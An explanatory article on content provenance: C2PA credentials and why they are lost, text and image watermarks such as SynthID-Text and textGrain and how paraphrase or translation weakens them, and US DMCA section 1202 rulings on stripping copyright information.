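Few images on websites carry a credential, so social platforms aren't the main reason that readers seldom see one. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports on a crawler that fetches images from websites, many of them news sites, and looks for manifests. On 1 July 2026, it found them in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. The share in May was 0.09%, but the increase is only 11 images.

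Thirteen of the 15 manifests were valid. One of the other two had an expired certificate, and the other belonged to an image that had changed after signing. IPTC says such a change is typically caused by a content delivery network, the servers that store and resize a site's images close to its readers. Four of the 15 images came from IPTC's own site. No camera maker signed any of the images. OpenAI signed six, IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva two.

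The crawl can't show whether an image without a manifest lost it on the way to the website or never had one. Few newsrooms sign their images yet, so most of the 99.78% probably never had one. Calculating a retention rate would require checking the same images before and after publication.

### Recovering a lost manifest

If the magazine stores a copy of the manifest in a database, a validator may be able to find it using a watermark or fingerprint that links the image to the stored copy. C2PA calls this link a soft binding.

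A validator can use a watermark to find the stored manifest only if the watermark contains the manifest's identifier, so one that only marks an image as AI-made isn't enough. With a fingerprint, the validator searches the database for a code close to the image's own.

Finding the right database can be a problem too. IPTC says that validators have to query every watermarking system registered with C2PA. One proposal is to add a second, openly readable watermark that indicates which system to query, but this isn't part of the specification yet.

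Neither method shows by itself that the image is unchanged. Young and colleagues therefore worked out how far a validator could trust each combination of results. They assumed that a secure online service had created and signed the file, and that it had also applied a watermark, computed a fingerprint and linked all three to a stored manifest. They then listed 60 combinations that attacks and errors could produce. Twenty gave high confidence, and all of them came down to the first two situations in this table:

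| What the validator finds | Confidence |
|---|---|
| A valid manifest in the file, with a matching hash | High |
| No manifest, but a watermark leads to a stored one with a matching hash | High |
| No manifest, and a watermark leads to a stored one whose hash doesn't match | Low |
| No manifest or watermark, only a fingerprint match | Lowest |
| None of these | None |

Young and colleagues point out that most files will fall in the last row until more people use C2PA, so the 20 out of 60 doesn't mean a validator would reach a confident result for a third of images.

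The second row covers only images that have lost their manifest but are otherwise unchanged, because the hash has to match exactly. Social sites commonly shrink or recompress photographs as well, which would put Duarte's picture in the third row even if the watermark led to the right manifest.

Young and colleagues suggest that public validators show only high-confidence results by default, and that investigators get access to the rest. Microsoft helped found C2PA, so it has an interest in a ranking that puts signed manifests first, but the reasoning is sound. A watermark can survive an edit that changes a picture's meaning, and only the hash would reveal the edit.

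This policy seems too strict for photo credits. A newspaper that wants to know who took a picture doesn't need proof that every byte is original. If a watermark or fingerprint leads to Duarte's manifest, an editor can compare the two images and credit her. IPTC recommends storing a small version of the original for this purpose.

### Reversal attacks

Young and colleagues also examined what they call reversal attacks, which make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. Some involve false records, while others rely on an accurate record that is easy to misread, such as a note that someone used AI on a small, unimportant part of a real photograph. If a platform labels the photograph "AI-generated" because of that note, people may dismiss the whole picture.

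The same thing can happen without an attacker. The magazine's editor removed only one buoy, but a crude label would make readers doubt the kelp too. Young and colleagues recommend showing where the image was edited and, where possible, a thumbnail of the original. They also want platforms to let users download the full manifest. They rely on up-to-date trust lists and on certificates that reflect how secure the signing device is to guard against false records.

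### Privacy objections

Credentials that stay attached to a photograph can also expose the person who took it. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, based on research that ended in mid-2025, notes that manifests can include exact locations and details about creators. Under the specification, identity and similar data should be optional, but a company could build a product that overrides this. The report also cites C2PA's own assessment of potential harms, in which C2PA acknowledges that governments might abuse the system. With AI tools, a manifest can also include the user's prompt, which may contain personal information.

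Nobody has to include a name, and the standard also allows redaction, in which a later program removes an assertion when it uses the file as an ingredient. Under C2PA's specification, a program may not redact the list of actions or the hash that ties the manifest to the content, and it has to record that it removed something. That record includes the assertion's label, so others can see what kind of information is missing. These rules prevent people from quietly deleting evidence of an edit, but they also mean that a photographer can't remove every trace.

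IPTC says many tools don't yet support redaction well. Until they do, it recommends "clean slate stamping", in which the publisher removes all existing manifests just before publication and adds a new one containing only information it is willing to vouch for. A photographer in danger can then prove their identity privately to the newsroom, which signs the published file.

Clean slate stamping protects people but discards the camera's record, so readers have to trust the publisher for everything that happened before the stamp. It would make sense to use it for sensitive pictures and keep the full chain for the rest. For a photograph of kelp, the chain does no obvious harm, and removing it would hide the AI edit unless the magazine declared it again. A publisher that uses clean slate stamping should keep the original file and its manifests privately, in case someone disputes the picture.

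The hardest objection concerns people who don't use credentials. The World Privacy Forum warns that missing metadata can count against content. IPTC's reply doesn't resolve this, because IPTC hopes that a missing credential will one day suggest that content may not be trustworthy. By that standard, more than 99% of the images in its crawl would be suspect. Young and colleagues are more cautious, giving the example of citizens who film human rights abuses without access to provenance tools. For now, a missing manifest isn't evidence of anything, and validators should display "no record found" instead of a warning.

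### Settings and checks for a publisher

Most losses that a publisher can prevent happen in its own systems. A magazine like *The Saltmarsh Quarterly* would need these settings:

1. **Image storage.** The content management system and delivery network keep metadata when they process images. According to IPTC, most delivery networks have a setting for this, and some can keep C2PA data specifically.
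2. **Signing.** A conformant tool signs every size of every image after resizing, with a secure timestamp. Signing only the full-size original leaves phone users with an invalid manifest or none.
3. **Identity.** The publisher's certificate covers its own name, the photographer's credit and the rights information.
4. **Ordinary metadata.** The program also writes the credit, the rights and any AI use in the unsigned IPTC fields, for software that can't read manifests. It should do this before signing, because a later change to the file could break the hash.
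5. **Recovery.** A database keeps each manifest with a thumbnail, and a watermark or fingerprint links to it.
6. **Privacy.** Someone decides which pictures need a clean slate, and the program removes prompts and locations that the magazine doesn't want to publish.

The main check is to download each size of a published image from the public website and open it in a validator such as IPTC's Origin Verify. The tester should confirm that the hash matches, that the signer is on the trust list and that the manifest includes the photographer's name, because a manifest can be valid without it.

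The next check is to post a signed image from a test account on each platform the magazine uses, note any label, then download the image and validate it again. It's worth trying both a phone and a computer, since Indicator found that the device affected the result.

Incoming pictures need checking too. OpenAI's *Content provenance* describes a service that looks for C2PA manifests and for SynthID, Google's watermark, which OpenAI also uses. The service reports the two results separately, and in the sample response it finds only the manifest. The magazine should store both results, because a combined "yes" wouldn't show which signal had survived. If the service finds neither, the picture may still be AI-generated, since the signals could have been lost or the picture could come from another company's tool.

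## What watermarks survive

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive when a website strips a photograph's manifest or someone pastes an AI answer into an email. But it usually carries little information. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the mark in Claude's text shows only that Claude was probably involved. It contains nothing about the user and doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. OpenAI's checking service returns a watermark result with fields for the outcome, the model and the time of creation, but none for an author, a licence or a source.

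A watermark in an AI summary of Mara Lindqvist's article could therefore tell a reader that a model wrote the summary, but not that Lindqvist did the reporting. If she wrote the article herself, it has no watermark to pass on, because a text watermark of this kind enters the words while a model is choosing them. (Image watermarks can carry an identifier that leads to a stored manifest, as the previous section described.)

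### The green-list test

The best-known text watermark, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, divides a model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models*, describe how it works:

1. Before the model picks each token, a program combines the few tokens before it with a secret key. The result determines which tokens are green at this position, usually a quarter or half of the vocabulary.
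2. The program adds a fixed bonus to the model's score for every green token, so the model picks green tokens more often than it otherwise would.
3. Later, a detector with the same key rebuilds the list for each position in a text and counts the green tokens.

People writing without the key use green tokens only as often as chance would predict. The detector measures how far a text exceeds that:

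z = (s − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here, s is the number of green tokens, T is the number of tokens tested, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary that is green. The count expected by chance is γT, and the square root is the standard deviation, the typical amount by which the count varies by chance. So z is the number of standard deviations by which s exceeds the expected count.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a model writes 200 tokens, about 150 English words, of which 70% are green:

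z = (140 − 100) / √50 = 5.7

With a threshold of 4, the detector would flag this text, and it would wrongly flag only about one unmarked text in 30,000. Now suppose that ordinary rewriting leaves 58% of the tokens green:

z = (116 − 100) / √50 = 2.3

The detector now misses the text. But if the rewritten text had 800 tokens with the same 58% green, it would pass the threshold:

z = (464 − 400) / √200 = 4.5

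Longer texts make a watermark easier to detect because the surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to the text's length, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length. To reach a z-score of 4, a text that is 70% green needs 100 tokens, and one that is 58% green needs 625.

Rewriting weakens a watermark by more than the share of words changed, because each green list depends on the preceding tokens and changing one word also changes the lists for the next few. If the list depends on one preceding token and an editor changes a quarter of the tokens at random, 56% of positions keep both their token and their list (0.75 × 0.75). If it depends on four, only 24% do. For a 400-token text that started at 70% green, z would fall from 8 to about 4.5 with one preceding token and 1.9 with four. Developers may still prefer the longer context because it makes the lists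 harder for outsiders to work out.

Gloaguen and colleagues designed a watermark for diffusion language models, a newer type of model that doesn't write from left to right. When such a model fills in a word, the preceding tokens may not exist yet, so the method uses the model's current probabilities for the missing tokens. With the same detector as before, it detected more than 99% of marked texts while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked ones.

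### Why short summaries lose the signal

Suppose a model wrote a long article with a green-list watermark, and another company's model condenses it to 80 tokens. The summary copies one 20-token sentence, of which 14 tokens are green. The other 60 tokens are new, so about 30 are green by chance. That makes about 44 green tokens out of 80, a z-score of 0.9. A longer summary wouldn't make the watermark easier to detect unless it copied more of the article.

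The summarising model may add its own watermark, but 80 tokens are too few to detect that one either. Even if 70% of them were green, z would be only 3.6. The European code of practice on marking AI content leaves out texts under 200 tokens, according to United Nations University, and many AI summaries are shorter than that.

The same thing happens when one agent rewrites another's text. Adobe gives the example of a company that uses a second model to put watermarked text into the company's house style. Nobody is trying to remove the watermark, and the second model may have no information about it. Adobe cites follow-up work by Kirchenbauer and colleagues in which the watermark could survive paraphrasing by people and machines, but detection sometimes needed considerably more text. If three companies' models each thoroughly rewrite a text in turn, a detector will probably find only the last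 model's watermark. Pipeline operators who need to know which models took part should record them in a log.

### How SynthID-Text chooses words

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024, and Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude. A language model normally chooses at random between several suitable words, weighted by how probable each one is. SynthID-Text replaces this random choice with a tournament that depends on a secret key, and doesn't give a bonus to a fixed list of words.

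Sebastian Raschka (2026) illustrates this with a sentence that begins "The weather today is cold and". The key and the preceding words give each candidate a set of bits:

| Next word | Probability | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| overcast | 30% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| gloomy | 15% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cloudy | 5% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With three bits, the system draws eight entries according to the probabilities and pairs them off. The same word can appear several times. Bit 1 decides the first round, bit 2 the second and bit 3 the final. An entry with a 1 beats an entry with a 0, and the system breaks ties at random. Suppose the draw is four greys, two overcasts, one gloomy and one cloudy. Grey beats overcast in the first round, and cloudy beats gloomy. If cloudy then wins a second-round tie and meets grey in the final, grey wins because its bit 3 is 1 and cloudy's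 is 0.

At the next position, the preceding words are different and so are the bits. "Overcast" will win some tournaments and "grey" others, so over many sentences the model uses each word about as often as it would without the watermark. But the winners have more 1s than chance would produce. A detector with the key recalculates the bits for a finished text and checks whether clearly more than half are 1s.

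Readers don't seem to notice any difference between watermarked and unmarked text. Anthropic reports that Google DeepMind served watermarked text to some Gemini users and found no significant change in how often they clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In a controlled comparison, people also rated the two equally good.

This method works only where more than one word would fit. Anthropic's example is the title of Newton's most famous work, where the only correct word after "Principia" is "Mathematica". Factual text and most code therefore contain less of the signal, although code comments can carry it. A summary that reads "Kelp cover in Sorrel Bay rose 38% between 2019 and 2025" leaves almost no room for different wording. News summaries are especially hard to watermark because they are both short and factual.

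Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the watermark and a complete rewrite to remove it. Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work* reports Google's warning that translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence.

Whether a translation carries Claude's watermark depends on which system wrote the final words. If Claude translates an article into Spanish, it chooses all the Spanish words, so the translation gets a new mark. If another tool translates Claude's English into Spanish, Claude's mark is mostly lost. Anthropic's two statements about translation are therefore both correct. One is that translations carry a watermark, and the other, which United Nations University quotes, is that the mark may not survive in text that someone has translated.

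That new mark can mislead people about authorship. If *The Saltmarsh Quarterly* has Claude translate Lindqvist's article, a detector may report that Claude was involved in the Spanish version, and readers could easily conclude that no person did the reporting. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns press offices about the same problem with releases that people wrote and Claude translated or tidied up. Proofreading is less of a risk, because correcting a few commas adds little text that could carry the watermark. A visible line naming the author, the translator and the tool would prevent the misunderstanding.

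### Detection after paraphrase and translation

OpenAI can detect its text watermark, textGrain, in about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%, according to Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026). ICTjournal's *Google et OpenAI renforcent le marquage des contenus générés par IA* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests on 400-token texts, detection fell from 92% to 17% when synonyms replaced a quarter of the words.

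If textGrain ties each word choice to the preceding words, as the methods above do, a drop this large is unsurprising. OpenAI says that textGrain "matched or exceeded" other methods such as SynthID-Text, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Those methods may therefore be just as fragile, though their developers haven't published results for the same test.

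Lowering the detection rate to 17% also makes a positive result less reliable. Suppose a magazine checks 1,000 submissions of about 200 tokens each, and 50 of them contain the watermark. If the detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag 40 marked texts and about 10 unmarked ones. If the writers had changed enough words to lower detection to 17%, it would flag only eight or nine marked texts and still about 10 unmarked ones, so more than half of the flagged texts would be unmarked.

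A stricter threshold reduces this problem. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, from December 2026, reports that its new watermark and detector catch 91% to 95% of marked texts at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In the example, that false-positive rate would wrongly flag about one writer. The detection rate measures how well the detector recognises the mark, so it isn't comparable with textGrain's 17% after editing.

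*Signature vs. Substance* (Guo, Smith and Uchendu, 2025) compared how well four watermarks survived paraphrasing and translation. The researchers generated texts with OPT-1.3B, a small older model from Meta, starting from web passages of 50 to 500 words. One version of Llama 3 then paraphrased the texts, and another translated them into French and back into English.

The researchers measured detection by AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen watermarked text higher than a randomly chosen unwatermarked one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

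| Watermark | Unchanged | Paraphrased | Translated into French and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| EWD, which gives more weight to free word choices | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| SIR, which sets the lists by meaning | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Unbiased, which preserves the model's word probabilities | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.59 |

Translating the text into another language and back weakened every watermark except SIR more than paraphrasing did. SIR's result is odd because it is based on meaning so that it can withstand paraphrasing, yet it scored lowest of the four on that test. The ranking may not hold elsewhere, since the tests used only one small model and one paraphraser, but the drop in all four scores is more convincing.

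AUC doesn't show how many watermarked texts a detector would catch at a fixed false-positive rate. A detector with an AUC of 0.87 could still miss most paraphrased texts if it is allowed to flag only 1% of unmarked texts. The test also mixes short and long passages, so it can't show how much text a detector needs after each change.

A watermark would probably be even harder to detect in a translation that stays in French, because back-translation restores some of the original English words, while a French version contains almost none of them. An early cross-language study from 2024, which Every describes, found that translation weakened three other watermarks, sometimes until detection was little better than guessing.

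OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about an earlier text watermark. BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool that can reveal whether text has been* quotes the company as saying the mark was effective against local changes such as paraphrasing but less robust against translation or rewording by another model. Local changes did more damage in the textGrain result, where swapping a quarter of the words was enough to hide most of the marks. The two statements may describe different methods, and "paraphrasing" can mean anything from changing a few words to rewriting the whole text.

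Tests of whether a watermark survives also need to measure whether the text keeps its meaning. Otherwise, a program that removed the mark by turning an article into nonsense would count as evidence against the watermark. Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) measured both the mark and the meaning when they tested recent watermarks against word changes, machine translation and paraphrasing.

### Text watermarks with an identifier

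A text watermark can carry a number instead of a yes or no. In principle, a publisher that runs its own model could watermark each summary with its own number and record Lindqvist's name, the licence and the link to her article under that number.

Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026), in *Look It Up*, tested such a method with numbers of 16 to 24 bits, where 24 bits allow about 16.8 million numbers. A codebook turns each number into a longer code of, for example, 127 bits. At each token, the program splits the vocabulary into two halves and favours the half that stands for the next bit of the code. To read the number, a detector recovers the bits and looks for the closest code in the codebook.

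The extra length lets the detector correct mistakes. In the 24-bit codebook, any two codes differ in at least 35 places, so the detector can still find the right code if up to 17 of the 127 bits are wrong.

For base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, recovery was nearly perfect with 200 tokens and strong with 127. Some instruction-trained models gave worse results on very short texts because they had fewer plausible words to choose from. This matters because a publisher would almost certainly use an instruction-trained model to write summaries.

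The method works better after words are deleted or lightly paraphrased than after words are added or the text is heavily rewritten. A watermark that encodes a number is also easier to break than a yes-or-no mark, because the number must be recovered exactly to identify the right author. The method might help a publisher trace verbatim copies of its own summaries. If another site rewrites them, a visible link to Lindqvist's article is more likely to survive.

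### Images, audio and video

A photograph has far more room for a watermark than a paragraph does, because it has millions of pixels and a program can change most of them slightly without anyone noticing. If the program spreads the watermark across the whole picture, cropping removes only part of it. Compression discards some fine detail but is designed to keep the picture looking the same, so a suitably designed watermark can survive that too.

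Google's SynthID for images, video and audio uses this approach. According to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026), its marks are meant to remain readable after cropping, compression, filters and screenshots. These changes most often invalidate or delete a manifest, so the two methods work well together. However, Young and colleagues note that robust watermarking techniques are lacking for images that contain only pure black and white, such as some scanned documents.

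AI editing can be more like translating a text than compressing a file, because many AI editors convert a picture into a compact internal description and generate a new picture from it. The new picture may look almost identical, but every pixel can be different, and nothing in the process is designed to preserve a pattern too faint to see.

The more of a picture an AI edit regenerates, the more it is likely to damage a watermark. Suppose Ines Duarte's photograph had a watermark containing an identifier when the magazine's editor removed the buoy. If the editing tool redrew only that patch, the other pixels would be unchanged and the identifier would probably still be readable. If it redrew the whole picture, the identifier might be lost, even though readers would see no difference beyond the missing buoy.

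The AI tool may also add its own watermark. A SynthID check covers media that people created or edited with AI, so a positive result on Duarte's photograph could mean that AI removed one buoy or generated the entire image. An editor could distinguish the two cases from a manifest, but not from a yes-or-no watermark. A magazine should therefore check incoming pictures before editing them, because editing may add a watermark or remove an existing one.

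Sound and video probably follow the same pattern. Compressing a recording keeps most of the original signal, but regenerating the speech with a voice model replaces it. If an AI service dubs a watermarked video into Spanish, the watermark in the pictures may remain while the one in the original voice track is lost with that track. A new watermark in the Spanish voice would identify the dubbing service, not the person who made the video.

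Google and OpenAI now both use the SynthID watermark for images and audio. OpenAI announced in May, in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), that it would add SynthID to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API, alongside C2PA manifests. It extended SynthID to supported audio in July. According to the May announcement, a watermark can survive changes such as screenshots better than a manifest, though a manifest can hold more information.

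In October, Kohli (2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*) announced a public Google website that detects content from the company's AI and its partners' tools. The site accepts images, video and audio and recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*).

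Google has marked more than 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio with SynthID, ICTjournal reports. Those totals don't show how many marks are still readable after people have edited and shared the files. OpenAI's announcement gives no survival rates either, and its help page says only that the signal "may persist through some edits or transformations". A builder who wants to rely on SynthID has to measure how well it survives the pipeline's own editing steps.

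As with manifests, a missing mark proves nothing, and both companies warn users about this.

Young and colleagues warn that attackers can use a public detector to learn how to defeat a watermark. They recommend that companies adopt safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before releasing a detector. OpenAI has been more cautious with text, initially giving access to the textGrain detector only to approved researchers and specialist organisations, so most publishers can't yet check a submission for the watermark.

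OpenAI and Anthropic differ in where they apply their text watermarks. OpenAI is marking text from ChatGPT and Codex in the European Union, where the law now requires it, and leaves the feature off by default for API customers. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to marking text worldwide from new models launched on or after 2 August 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations", which fits the company's own test results.

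### The impossibility argument

Better engineering could improve all these figures, but there may be a limit. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues argue that strong watermarking is impossible. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with realistic computing power can't erase it without noticeably lowering the quality of the content.

Their proof rests on two assumptions:

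- The attacker can judge whether a changed version is still as good a response to the prompt.
- The attacker can make small changes that often preserve quality, and enough of these changes can lead from one good response to practically any other.

To avoid false positives, a watermark detector must leave unflagged nearly all the possible good responses to a prompt, such as competent 500-word essays on kelp, because people could have written them. Watermarked essays are therefore a small minority of the good ones. An attacker who makes enough random changes to a watermarked essay, keeping only those that preserve quality, ends up with a more or less random good essay, which is almost certainly not watermarked.

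The argument applies to any watermark design, and the attacker doesn't need the key. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues also tested the idea on three text watermarks, including the green list, and erased all three with only a small loss of quality.

The second assumption is easier to dispute. In a legal contract or a long computer program, one change may require many others, so a series of small, harmless changes may never get far from the original. But such texts also have fewer free choices, which makes them hard to watermark. The first assumption becomes more plausible as AI models get better at judging quality. The argument seems sound for ordinary prose and pictures.

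A watermark can be useful even if a determined attacker can remove it. Many people who repost an AI image or paste an AI answer don't try to hide where it came from, and in those cases a mark that survives a screenshot or a few edited sentences is enough. The impossibility result rules out relying on a watermark against someone who wants to deceive, such as a propagandist, but it has little bearing on whether a watermark survives when a website compresses its pictures.

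In a text pipeline, ordinary rewriting is a bigger problem for watermarks than deliberate attacks, because routine summarising or translating can remove them. The drop to 17% in OpenAI's test came from replacing only a quarter of the words, and most summaries change far more than that.

Attackers can also forge a watermark. This could make a person's own writing look like a model's, so a positive result shouldn't be the only evidence against an author. A team at ETH Zürich forged watermarks in about 80% of attempts and removed them in about 85%, according to MIT Technology Review's *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024), though these rates may not apply to current methods. Nikola Jovanović, a PhD student at ETH Zürich, told the magazine that watermarks were still the most promising way to detect AI content.

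Anthropic responds to the removal problem by suggesting that if someone replaces every word, it's arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is a reasonable reply when the question is whether a model wrote the words, but it doesn't work for credit, because a summary that shares no wording with Lindqvist's article can still depend entirely on her reporting.

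## When removing copyright information is unlawful

US law gives Mara Lindqvist no general right to have her name on work that draws on her reporting. The closest thing to one is section 1202 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which under some conditions prohibits removing copyright management information (CMI). CMI is information conveyed with a work that identifies the work, its author, its owner or its terms of use.

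Programmers, artists and news publishers have all sued AI companies under section 1202, and lawyers disagreed early on about whether these claims would succeed. Crouch (2024), in *Raw Story v. OpenAI*, put them among the weakest copyright claims against AI. A month later, Levi and Broitman (2024), in *Digital Millennium Copyright Act Claims in AI-Training Cases*, ranked the issue as equal in importance to fair use, the doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent. Most rulings since then support Crouch's view.

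### What the statute protects

Copyright management information (CMI) includes a work's title, author, copyright owner and terms of use, as well as identifying numbers, symbols or links that refer to that information. It must be "conveyed in connection with" copies or displays of the work, but it doesn't have to be digital. In *Murphy v. Millennium Radio Group* (2011), a federal appeals court held that a photographer's printed credit beside a magazine picture counted as CMI.

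Applied to the kelp article, the list gives roughly this result:

| Item on the page | Is it CMI? |
|---|---|
| The headline | Yes, as the title |
| "By Mara Lindqvist" | Yes, as the author's name |
| *The Saltmarsh Quarterly* | Yes, if the magazine owns the copyright |
| "CC BY-SA 4.0" and the link to the licence | Yes, as terms of use and a link to them |
| Ines Duarte's name in the caption | Yes, for the photograph |
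| The photograph's Content Credential | Probably, where it names Duarte or states the rights |
| The article's web address | Possibly, but courts set a high bar |
| Tomas Okafor's name | No, because he is quoted and isn't the author |
| The link to Adeyemi and Roth's study | Probably not, because it identifies a different work |

Section 1202 therefore protects credit for a whole work but does little to protect citations for individual claims. A website that republished the article with Lindqvist's byline and licence but deleted the link to the source of the 38% figure would probably not violate this law.

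### Removal, distribution and two states of mind

The statute treats these as separate wrongs:

- **Removal:** intentionally removing or altering CMI without permission.
- **Distribution:** distributing copies of a work while knowing that someone removed or altered its CMI without permission.
- **False information:** knowingly providing or distributing false CMI, with the intent to cause, help or hide infringement.

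For removal and distribution, the copyright owner also has to prove a second state of mind. As the text quoted by Contreras (2026) puts it, the person must know, or have "reasonable grounds to know", that the act will "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" an infringement. (In a criminal case, only actual knowledge will do.)

If an editor deliberately cuts Duarte's caption to save space, and the magazine has the right to print the picture, the second condition isn't met, because the editor had no reason to expect that removing the credit would lead to infringement. If the editor had instead dropped the caption through carelessness, the first condition might not be met either.

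The leading case on software that strips metadata is *Stevens v. CoreLogic*, decided in 2018 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Two photographers sued CoreLogic, whose property-listing software resized the photographs that estate agents uploaded and dropped the metadata, including fields that could hold the photographer's name.

The two photographers who sued CoreLogic lost because they couldn't show that the missing metadata made infringement likely. The court held that a general possibility of infringement wasn't enough. They needed specific evidence, such as a past pattern of people exploiting missing metadata, that the company knew or should have known the probable effect of removing it. The photographers had never used metadata to prevent or detect infringement. CoreLogic's software also left visible credits in place, and within months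 of the lawsuit the company changed it to preserve metadata.

That reasoning covers many of the losses described in earlier sections, such as an image server that drops a Content Credential while making a smaller copy. It would be less helpful to a company that received repeated complaints about specific stolen photographs and kept stripping their metadata.

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, considered similar claims by a photographer who found his pictures on Shutterstock. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *McGucken v. Shutterstock, Inc*, the lower court found no evidence of the knowledge or intent that section 1202 requires, and the Second Circuit agreed. But the appeals court revived his separate infringement case, as Mealey's reported in February 2026, so losing a CMI claim doesn't mean the use was lawful.

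The rule on false information is even harder to satisfy because it requires actual intent. Law360's *Al Jazeera Beats DMCA Claim, For Now, In Storm Video Suit* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed videographers' claim that Al Jazeera had falsified the credit on storm footage posted to YouTube. The videographers hadn't plausibly alleged that Al Jazeera meant to facilitate infringement, though the judge let them amend the complaint. An AI summary with the wrong byline would probably raise the same problem, since a model's confusion of two names isn't an attempt to facilitate infringement and its operator may not know about the mistake.

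### What 1,000 articles could cost

A successful claimant can choose statutory damages, which don't require proof of a financial loss. For section 1202, they are $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. If a website unlawfully removed the bylines from 1,000 articles, with one violation each, the range would be:

1,000 × $2,500 = $2.5 million

1,000 × $25,000 = $25 million

How courts count violations can therefore matter as much as the rate. In *McClatchey v. Associated Press* (2007), a federal court in Pennsylvania treated the distribution of one photograph to many subscribers as a single violation. Under that approach, the total wouldn't grow with the number of readers. The owner might still argue that removing a byline and publishing the stripped article were two violations, which would double both figures. A judge can also reduce or cancel the award if the violator proves it had no reason to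 think its acts were unlawful.

Ordinary copyright law allows statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work in most cases, and more for wilful infringement. But owners can claim them only if they registered the work in time, and many news sites don't register each article. Most courts haven't required registration for section 1202 claims, which helps explain why news publishers use them. Raw Story and AlterNet, two US news sites, had together published more than 400,000 articles, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024). Damages for one section 1202 violation per article would total at least $1 billion.

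### Claims about collecting and training

Training data loses bylines early, when developers extract text from web pages. OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2 says the company used two tools for this, Dragnet and Newspaper. Like the extractors in the opening section, they keep the main text and discard most of the rest. News publishers have argued that using such tools unlawfully removes copyright information.

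To have standing in a US federal court, a claimant must show a concrete injury, not just a broken rule. Two judges in the same New York court disagreed about whether a missing byline in a training dataset counts as such an injury.

In November 2024, Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the case brought by Raw Story and AlterNet. She found no concrete injury from OpenAI's internal use of articles stripped of copyright information, and thought it unlikely that ChatGPT would reproduce one of them. Judge Jed Rakoff reached the opposite conclusion in a case brought by *The Intercept*. Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) explains that he compared the injury to ordinary copyright infringement, where the law has long recognised harm to the owner's property and to the incentive to create. He let the removal claim against OpenAI continue, but not the distribution claim.

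Rakoff's comparison is partly persuasive, because a copyright owner can sue over an unauthorised copy that nobody else has seen. But a byline is meant to tell readers who wrote something, and a training dataset has no readers in the usual sense. The publishers' best reply is that removing bylines from the dataset makes later credit impossible. That reply is less persuasive because training doesn't normally leave models with a record of their sources anyway.

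The Second Circuit heard Raw Story's appeal on 18 March 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that tracks AI copyright cases. The court doesn't seem to have ruled yet. Its decision could also affect Ziff Davis, the publisher of *PCMag* and *Mashable*, which sued OpenAI in 2025 and made a similar allegation about removed copyright information.

Whether removing copyright information is unlawful can depend on whether there was an infringement to conceal. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors alleged that Meta had stripped copyright notices from their books before using them to train its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria initially let the claim continue because Meta might have removed the notices to keep Llama from outputting them and revealing its training data.

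In June 2025, Judge Chhabria ruled that Meta's training on those books was fair use, and the claim over removed copyright management information (CMI) failed two days later. Chhabria (2025) reasoned that because a reasonable belief in fair use already defeats the required intent in the Ninth Circuit, an actual fair use should too, at least when the company also believed its use was fair. A company that removes CMI to assist a use that is lawful, and that it believes is lawful, cannot be intending to conceal an infringement.

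The removal claim therefore depends on whether the training was fair use. If another court finds that a company's training was not fair use, removing the same information could be unlawful, unless the company reasonably believed the training was fair use. The judge's fair-use ruling also relied on these authors' weak evidence of harm to the market for their books, and he made clear that other authors might win.

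**Whether the removal was intentional.** The 2026 case *Beaulier v. Meta* deals most directly with how pipelines work. Austin Beaulier publishes 3D models under Creative Commons licences on sites such as Sketchfab, where he used a feature to add a machine-readable "NoAI" tag to each model's page. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Beaulier v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, he alleged that Meta found his models through an academic dataset, downloaded them and converted them into a training format that kept the shapes but dropped the tag, credit and licence.

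At this stage, the court accepted that the tag and the licence data were CMI, that Meta had removed them, and that it had grounds to know it was doing so. But the court found he hadn't shown that Meta removed them intentionally. He had described a uniform process that converted files to make them usable, and the court regarded the loss of metadata as a side effect. It compared this to software that crops a photograph into a thumbnail and happens to cut off the credit.

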